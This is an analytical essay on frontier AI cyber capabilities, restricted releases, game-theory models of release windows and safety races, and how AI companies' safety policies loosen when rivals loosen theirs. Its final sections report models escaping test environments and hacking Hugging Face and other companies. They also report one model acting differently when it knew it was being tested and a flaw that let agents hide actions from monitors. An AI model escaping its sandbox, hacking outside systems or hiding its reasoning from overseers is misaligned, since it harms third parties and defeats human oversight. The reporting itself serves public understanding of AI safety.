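OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described the order of the model's release and said OpenAI planned to widen access to less restricted cyber features through its Daybreak programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also began with restricted access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

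For a time, even vetted users could not use Mythos 5, one of the unfiltered Claude models. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls and gave its approval. During the interruption, access depended on the government as well as on Anthropic's own threshold.

By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page described Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.2 cost less than a third as much per token as Mythos Preview had, but only vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for it.

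The page also shows that these skills had spread to other Anthropic models. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of long attacks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, higher than the 61.7% of Mythos 5.1, a restricted model. Epoch AI had listed Mythos Preview at 29.2% in June, although the tasks may have changed since. Opus 5.5 belongs to a less expensive line of models that Anthropic sells with safeguards on. Anthropic now mostly restricts the removal of safeguards, and restricts access to capable models much less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but the two companies' scores are based on different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

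### A game with a laboratory, a defender and an attacker

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-player game to study how long a laboratory should give defenders such a head start. The laboratory moves first by committing to a window of *W* weeks, during which only the defender has the new model. If *W* = 0, everyone gets the model at once. In an embargo, nobody gets it and both sides keep the previous model.

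The defender and the attacker then race over each flaw in some software. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker has to find the flaw, either independently or by studying a shipped patch, and build an exploit. Each week, a player tries one step and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model it uses. Once the attacker has an exploit, it can attack every week, but the damage falls as more users install the patch.

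If a step succeeds with probability *κ* each week, it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance of building an exploit at 0.14 with Opus 4.6 and 0.26 with Mythos Preview. The chance of finding a flaw rises from 0.22 to 0.31. An attacker with Mythos Preview therefore needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks. The same sum for both sides, leaving out the route through a shipped patch, gives these averages for one flaw:

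| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides switch from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the defender works faster but goes from a week and a half behind the attacker to three weeks behind. This is because the attacker has fewer steps to complete, and exploit-building improved more than any defensive skill. If only the defender switches, the patch ships first. The outcome therefore depends more on the gap between the two sides' models, in practice one generation, than on how good the shared model is. Landolt and colleagues found that giving both sides every new model from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview left the defender's losses almost unchanged and made attacks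 more frequent.

The laboratory also loses something by waiting. Its payoff is

*U* = *u* − *c* × *W*,

where *u* is the defender's welfare and *c* is the weekly cost of keeping the model private. One unit of welfare is the damage that an exploit does in a week when nobody has installed a patch. With two flaws and *c* = 0.05, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, or 168 days. It improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units compared with immediate release and costs the laboratory 1.2. Counted from 7 April, that window would have closed on 22 September. Anthropic made a public release after 63 days, but the game has no safeguards in it, so it cannot say whether Fable 5 ended the defenders' head start or preserved most of it.

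The figure of 168 days is fragile. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 84 days. Nobody knows how much is lost by delaying release, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose one for which the best answer was neither immediate release nor an embargo. GPT-5.1 estimated the weekly probabilities from published test scores while playing five expert characters, which were also written by AI. Landolt and colleagues claim to have found a useful strategy, not an exact duration. When they varied the probabilities in 150 trials for this release, some head start beat immediate release in 95% of them.

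The real case weakens even that result, because the game has one defender, who gets the model on the first day. Project Glasswing had about 200 members by June, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would eventually need such tools. A hospital outside the programme benefited only if its suppliers were members or received a report from a member.

The game also has only one laboratory, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to later work. Suppose a rival sells a fully comparable system without safeguards after six weeks. The attacker then has the capability from week six, so the last 18 weeks of a 24-week window no longer hold the attacker back, but they still cost the first laboratory sales. Six weeks is also shorter than the ten weeks a defender needs on average to ship a patch. A laboratory that expects such a rival has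 a reason to shorten its window.

### Did rivals end the restriction or copy it?

Sceptics of Mythos Preview argued in the spring that GPT-5.5 was just as good and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no disaster. If so, Anthropic's caution had gained a few weeks at most, and perhaps had not been necessary. The argument is strongest for finding flaws, which publicly available models could already do well. For exploits, it relies on the early version of Mythos Preview and on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence, because it covers a short period and attackers do not usually say which tools they used.

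The releases since June suggest that rivals are closer to imitating Anthropic's restriction than undercutting it. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell their strongest general models to the public with the dangerous cyber features blocked, and offer those features to selected users. Google also restricted access to its new model at first, though cybersecurity may not have been the reason. Security teams still had to apply for Mythos 5.2 in November, a restriction that would have been pointless if a rival had offered the same abilities to anyone.

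Other companies may not have copied Anthropic, and each might have settled on the same arrangement even if Mythos Preview had never existed. OpenAI already had a safety policy with levels for cybersecurity, and companies have their own reasons to restrict these features. Security teams will pay for special access, and a provider whose model helps to shut down a hospital can expect lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. A company also loses few customers by refusing to write exploits for strangers. Withholding the general model, as Anthropic had done for nine weeks, would be much harder to keep up.

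How long the restriction lasted therefore depends on what the user wanted. A programmer who wanted a Mythos-class model's general abilities waited 63 days. Someone who wanted help with exploits and could not pass a company's checks still could not get it from Anthropic after seven months, unless they got around the safeguards on Fable 5. They could also try to get around the safeguards on a rival's model, so the weakest safeguards among comparable models matter most to them. Their other option is an open-weight model, and AISI found one that was only four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

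## Safety policies that let a company relax if rivals do

Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their strongest hacking features from the general public in 2026, but neither has promised to stay that careful whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's safety policy allows it to lower its requirements after a rival's careless release. In its own policy, Anthropic makes a more modest set of promises and adds stricter ones if its rivals are careful too, or if none is close behind.

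### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. Above the High level it has a Critical one, for capabilities that could create new ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards against those while it is still developing the system. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced a revision on 15 April 2025, covers the case in which another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements in response, but it must

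1. first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has actually changed,
2. publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment,
3. assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
4. still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The announcement does not finish the comparison in the last condition. Presumably OpenAI meant more protective than the rival's safeguards.

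OpenAI can use the clause only after a rival's actual release, not in anticipation of one. The third condition is probably the hardest to meet, because a rival's release does little to protect OpenAI's own users from accidents. The condition is weaker against a series of small adjustments, because each is measured from a baseline level of risk that earlier releases have already raised. OpenAI also judges its own compliance. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

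The second condition means that any use of the clause should leave a public record. OpenAI does not appear to have used it for either of its best-known releases since then. It compared gpt-oss with rival models, but it had judged gpt-oss to be below High, so there was no requirement to relax. It gave only a small group access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities. The 2025 wording may not last. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

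### How Anthropic's exception became its starting point

Anthropic was the first company to have an escape clause. According to GovAI's analysis, the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a situation in which a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI would help with the defence. The second version, from October 2024, made the clause easier to use by allowing Anthropic to reduce its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government to regulate.

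Few readers noticed the clause, which was in a footnote. Anthropic's main promise was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Many readers took this as a binding commitment to pause if necessary. In GovAI's view, Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise and stopped defining safeguards for models two levels ahead of current ones. Anthropic's plan to protect its most capable future models against theft by states, to a standard known as RAND Security Level 4, became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic had also promised that once its models could do an entry-level researcher's job, it would argue in detail that it had made them safe. This became a recommendation too, and Anthropic set the threshold that triggers it much higher. The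 existing protections stayed, including filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, checks on users who want exemptions from the filters, and controls against theft of the weights.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the developers with the weakest protections would otherwise "set the pace". It added that a careful company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research and serve the public, which could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused.

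Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives further reasons for the change, drawn from two and a half years of trying to apply the policy. The company's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, and a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too unclear to persuade many of them. It also described the political climate as hostile to regulation. Some of the strictest protections may be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND judged its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

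Another reason, according to GovAI, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to find that it had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The argument about pace depends on the premise that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front, which outsiders may not share. Someone who thinks the company's presence there mostly speeds up the race will see much less harm in its falling behind. The argument also gives a company a better reason to resume training new models than to stop filtering requests about nerve agents, because a pause in training makes it fall behind while the filters lose it very little ground. Anthropic's policy accordingly keeps the filters whatever other developers do.

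### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The two sets of measures are nearly the same for AI that could help with known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard there even if its rivals don't, but they differ for AI that can automate research.

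At that threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for signs of sabotage, and to test its models for dangerous tendencies. It also plans to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. The industry recommendation is far more demanding. Under it, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should cover insiders up to the chief executive, and the chance that the developer has trained dangerous goals into its models. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

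Anthropic describes its plans in more detail in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments, though it grades itself on them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists one goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. For that goal, Anthropic built an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters and compared it with the paid outsiders' results from April to September.

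Anthropic then revised the policy four times in under five months. In the April revision, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. Later changes gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the company's board, the power to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, narrowed the research threshold. In mid-November, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still relied on that version as the company's current policy.

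### Three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic's promises about rivals are now in an appendix first included in version 3.0 of its safety policy. Most of them concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has such a model or will have one imminently, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
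| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

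The first two rows don't cover the case that originally worried Anthropic. Suppose three rivals have highly capable models, and two of them handle the danger well but the third does not. Anthropic isn't in the lead, and not every rival has strong measures, so neither promise to delay applies. The promise in the second row stops applying if even one rival is careless, however many others are careful.

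Missing information can also keep Anthropic's two promises to delay from applying. Both require clear or strong evidence about rivals, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough to tell whether a scenario applies. OpenAI's requirements, by contrast, stay in place if it can't find out what a rival has done, because it must confirm that the landscape has changed before relaxing them. GovAI notes that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them, but now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

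Even a lead gives limited protection. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of its nearest rival, regards a lead of more than three months as significant, and stops to work on safety while the rival continues at the same speed. After three months, the promise to delay would lapse. Anthropic could keep waiting, but the appendix would not require it to.

These rules stopped being hypothetical in November 2026. Anthropic counts the research threshold as crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as crossed if AI capabilities advance at twice the normal pace, AI plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Twice the normal pace means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

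Zinner found in Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing that the company declared the threshold met on 10 November. It based this on what it expected from future models, and had written the day before that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed it. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that models had not crossed the threshold by then.

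Anthropic's declaration fits the case for dropping the automatic pause. The company could have kept disputing that the threshold had been crossed, but perhaps admitted it because doing so no longer forces the company to stop. However, its stock listing also gave it a legal reason to be candid with investors.

It is harder to tell which row of the table now applies. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". For the first scenario, it would need clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model. But Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. For the second, it would need internal information from its rivals, and Anthropic's own conduct suggests they are likely to share little. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders,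 acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot of METR's findings about its speed, partly because they might help others go faster, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

### When the comparison carries the decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy also requires it to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk other companies' models already pose.

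Extra duties begin when two things are true. Anthropic has concluded that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it is going ahead partly because its own marginal contribution is small. It must then describe

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors,
- how far that comparison influenced its assessment,
- what good, if any, comes of keeping its models available or pushing capabilities further, and
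- what it has done to warn the public and to press for regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But if marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

This is a stronger check than a footnote, because the trust's members are not supposed to answer to the company's investors, and Anthropic would have to put in writing that the risk was high and that it was proceeding anyway. But the company itself decides whether the comparison played a major role or only a partial one. The board and the trust also approve a report that comes out a few times a year, not each release, so a model could reach the public before they have reviewed the argument. GovAI would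 have preferred a promise that the board must approve any model above a certain capability level.

### Other companies

A safety policy can depend on competitors even if it has no separate passage about them. Meta's test is whether its own model is necessary for a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally capable model can relax Meta's requirements without any change to the policy's text. Before OpenAI could lower its requirements to the same extent, it would have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival.

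Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA had set no conditions for halting a release, so they had even less to relax. The reasoning for relaxing if rivals do has supporters beyond the two companies that wrote it down most fully. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested early in 2026 that no single company could slow down without action by regulators. That is an opinion about the industry, and it doesn't show how Google DeepMind would apply its own policy.

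### Two promises and a careless rival

A company's promise to stay more protective than its weakest rival guarantees little, because the level it requires falls when that rival cuts its safeguards. As a hypothetical example, suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and companies P, Q and R score 80, 70 and 50. P and Q each promise to stay at least five points above their weakest competitor, and promise nothing else. If R then cuts its safeguards to 20, P and Q can both drop to 25 without breaking their promises.

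P and Q may now both lower their bars to 25, and if competition is fierce they probably will. If R lowered its bar to 0, they could go to 5. The promise fixes only how far they stay above R, so R determines the height of all three bars.

To see how much harm this does, suppose that P has 100 million users, Q has 60 million and R has one million, and that every point below 100 leads to one serious accident a year per million users.

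| Stage | R | P | Q | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 80 | 70 | 3,850 |
| R lowers its bar | 20 | 80 | 70 | 3,880 |
| P and Q go as low as they promised | 20 | 25 | 25 | 12,080 |

R's carelessness causes 30 extra accidents, and P and Q's response causes 8,200, even though both kept their promises. If P and Q had also promised never to go below 60, the total could not have exceeded 6,480. A fixed minimum prevents more accidents here than the margin over R, because most people use P and Q.

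If R goes out of business, P and Q become each other's weakest rival. The promise then requires each to stay five points above the other, which is impossible.

OpenAI's clause is better than the promise in the example. If the accidents counted as severe harm, the third condition would forbid P from going down to 25, because that would more than double the accidents. The clause might still allow P to drop a filter against deliberate misuse if R's unfiltered model was equally capable and easy to find. Under an Anthropic-style policy, P would keep its company plan, which does not depend on what R does. But P would not have to keep the stricter promises in the second row of Appendix A as long as R had a highly capable model with weak safeguards.

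### Does a conditional promise bind anyone?

Critics of version 3.0 reply that a promise matters only when it is hard to keep, and that Anthropic's now lapses exactly then. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads the appendix as a commitment to safety only if Anthropic is in the lead, and only until it changes its mind. He adds that where rivals do better, Anthropic will try to match them but won't delay if it fails. That is true of the third scenario, but in the second Anthropic promises to wait. His broader complaint is harder to answer. For outsiders, the point of the old levels was to constrain Anthropic, and a "strong argument" for safety, which the company itself evaluates, constrains it much less.

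Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls an earlier criticism of Anthropic's separate June 2026 offer to slow down if every rival did the same, which described the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." The second scenario in Appendix A has a milder form of this weakness, because it counts only rivals that have a highly capable model or soon will. The condition might conceivably hold with two or three such rivals, but it almost certainly won't with ten.

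Defenders reply that the old promise was also conditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone inside Anthropic, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but concedes that it was easy to think otherwise. That language technically weakens the charge of a broken promise but doesn't change much in substance, because the company benefited from the stricter reading for more than two years. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* argues that walking back a promise does harm even when there is a strong reason to do it, and reports that some outsiders now consider such commitments by AI companies worthless.

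GovAI's analysts at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but they came to favor it over two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to describe its marginal risk as small even if it wasn't. The analysts prefer that Anthropic dropped the promise, explained why and published more about its risks, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow.

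They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pause promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk will cause the same alarm. A real pause could also have convinced others that the danger was serious, but they were less worried than other critics about losing that benefit because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Their conclusion depends heavily on this judgement. If the old promise had a good chance of holding, dropping it did more harm than they acknowledge.

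### Falling behind and pulling others up

The strongest argument for conditional promises is that a company stopping alone would change little except who leads. An Anthropic executive told *TIME*, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He favours slowing down and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic has slowed its own work, but that is separate from what its policy obliges it to do.

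Amodei also claims that a careful company near the front improves the others, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

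Some evidence suggests that safety practices spread between companies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that some companies now use similar filters against biological weapons. GovAI counts eleven companies that followed, and notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on these policies. The timing does not prove that Anthropic's example caused all of these changes, and adopting a policy is easier than keeping to it when it becomes expensive.

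In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz grants that the hiring effect is real but worries that candidates will cite whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead the other companies. His main objection is that being ahead accelerates the whole field, which Amodei admits, though Amodei also says it pulls others up with more force. Mowshowitz thinks the "top" is still badly inadequate, so the stronger pull doesn't justify the extra speed, particularly as Amodei accepts that the effect works to some extent from second place.

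Companies that copy one another's safety policies can also copy a decision to weaken them. GovAI expected this to be one of the main drawbacks of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Many companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and they might now weaken their promises, especially about pausing, without adding the Risk Reports and Roadmap that Anthropic offered in exchange. OpenAI's clause guards against this kind of copying, which Anthropic's rewrite did not, because it permits a change only in response to a rival's release, not a rival's new policy.

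GovAI also argued from Anthropic's own reasoning that if no company can practically be careful alone, all of them need binding rules. In the spring, its analysts thought Anthropic was doing too little to get such rules. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had written that sufficient regulation wasn't "looking likely". In November, Amodei published an outline for a federal law covering every frontier developer.

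## Slowing down alone: the pauses of 2026

In the essay outlining his proposed law, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI had stopped parts of its training twice since July. Both companies' safety policies rest on the argument that a developer that slows down alone loses ground and changes little. A mathematical model of a technology race helps show when that is true.

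### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, and only its safety level affects the outcome. With probability *s* the winner's AI works as intended; otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

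A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum *μ* determines how much skill counts compared with cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1 and *μ* is 1.5, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both start with complete safety, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises that chance by 0.01/1.5, or 0.67 percentage points. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so this adds 0.0067 to the team's expected value. But the team also accepts a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety, and its rival reasons the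 same way.

Both keep cutting until another small cut would gain as much as it costs. With *n* teams this happens when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. In the example, *s* is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. Each team can now expect 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, less than the 0.5 each would have had if both had stayed fully safe.

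The chance of disaster changes with the number of teams, their enmity and what they know about one another. These are the model's results when *μ* is 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

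More teams and more hostility make a disaster more likely throughout the table. So does more knowledge of capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. The second team can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. If it holds back, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*) from the leader's success, where *e* is the level of hostility. Overtaking and holding back are worth the same to it when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can't be any safer than that without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

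The rule that more teams raise the risk has an exception when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

An EA Forum entry on AI races warns that the finding about knowledge might encourage teams to be secretive, which would make it harder for them to trust one another. The entry adds that describing AI as a winner-take-all race may itself make cooperation less likely.

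### What one careful team can change

In the model, the teams choose their safety levels at the same time, so no team can influence the others by committing first. If one of the two teams in the first example instead publicly commits to complete safety, and its rival believes it, the rival's best reply is to raise its own safety from 0.75 to about 0.90. The rival is now more likely to win, so it would more often be harmed by a disaster of its own making. The chance of disaster falls from 25% to 5.5%. The careful team's expected value also rises, from 0.375 to 0.44.

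If the rival stays at 0.75, the chance of disaster still falls to 16%, but the careful team's expected value drops to 0.35.

Caution puts a team at a much greater disadvantage if its rival knows the size of the gap between them. If the careful team is 0.3 ahead, the rival can overtake it by setting its own safety just below 0.7, and will do so when *e* is 1. The careful team then loses the race, but the chance of disaster is 30%, compared with 70% if it had competed in the usual way. A company might accept that trade, but only if it cares more about avoiding disaster than about winning.

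Unlike the teams in the model, real companies release several systems a year and no company wins for good, so the safety of the second company's system matters too. The model fits best if at some point the leading company gains a lasting advantage, for example because its AI takes over the research.

Rivals had already influenced companies' timing before 2026. OpenAI's staff hurried to speak first about GPT-2 because they expected Google to publish a similar system, though they put out only a warning and a partial release. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that the upcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, competitors were rushing out models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests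 anyway. After almost a week, the team decided that the model was weaker than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei described the delay as painful, but the good test result kept it short.

### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models broke out of the closed test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that the models hacked Hugging Face and four other services it did not name. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

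Other companies had similar accidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported on 5 August that its Muse model had got into another company's systems after an outside tester misconfigured an exercise. Google admitted on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. In two of those cases Gemini found passwords and other credentials in a public repository.

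Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic held back both training and releases:

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| announced 7 August | OpenAI | release of GPT-6 Astra and parts of its development | cleared for release on 1 September |
| announced 18 August | OpenAI | reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | two weeks |
| announced 18 August | OpenAI | its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | until 28 August |
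| 20 September | OpenAI | reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI | release of GPT-6.1 Astra | shelved |
| announced 30 November | Anthropic | general release of new frontier models | until its misuse filters improve |
| announced 30 November | Anthropic | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks, from November to January |

Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the developer rewards the model for doing tasks well. The developer often gives the model tools and lets it run code during that stage, so the model has more chances to break into something.

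OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, which had no part in the attack, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It then isolated risky work more strictly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on its strongest models. Staff are expected to stop an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about it is a false alarm.

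The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. The company could have used that power for research, so this is an example of the race model's trade of speed for safety. The company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total that outsiders could check.

*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) describes the slowdown as possibly the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much the slowdown delayed Astra's public release.

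By 1 September 2026, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was satisfied that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests written to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave each model very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets nearby. Sol went for the targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

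In an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez (2026) questions how much such results mean. Outside testers found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they could not judge whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause made OpenAI's laboratory more secure but did not settle whether Astra was safe.

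### OpenAI stops again

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models and sent teams of AI agents to attack its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had exploited and resumed training on 1 October.

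The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training now runs without internet access. The agents had also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web uses, so this pause helped people outside OpenAI too.

Eleven days was a short time for such an overhaul. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, reported several more weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI replied that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

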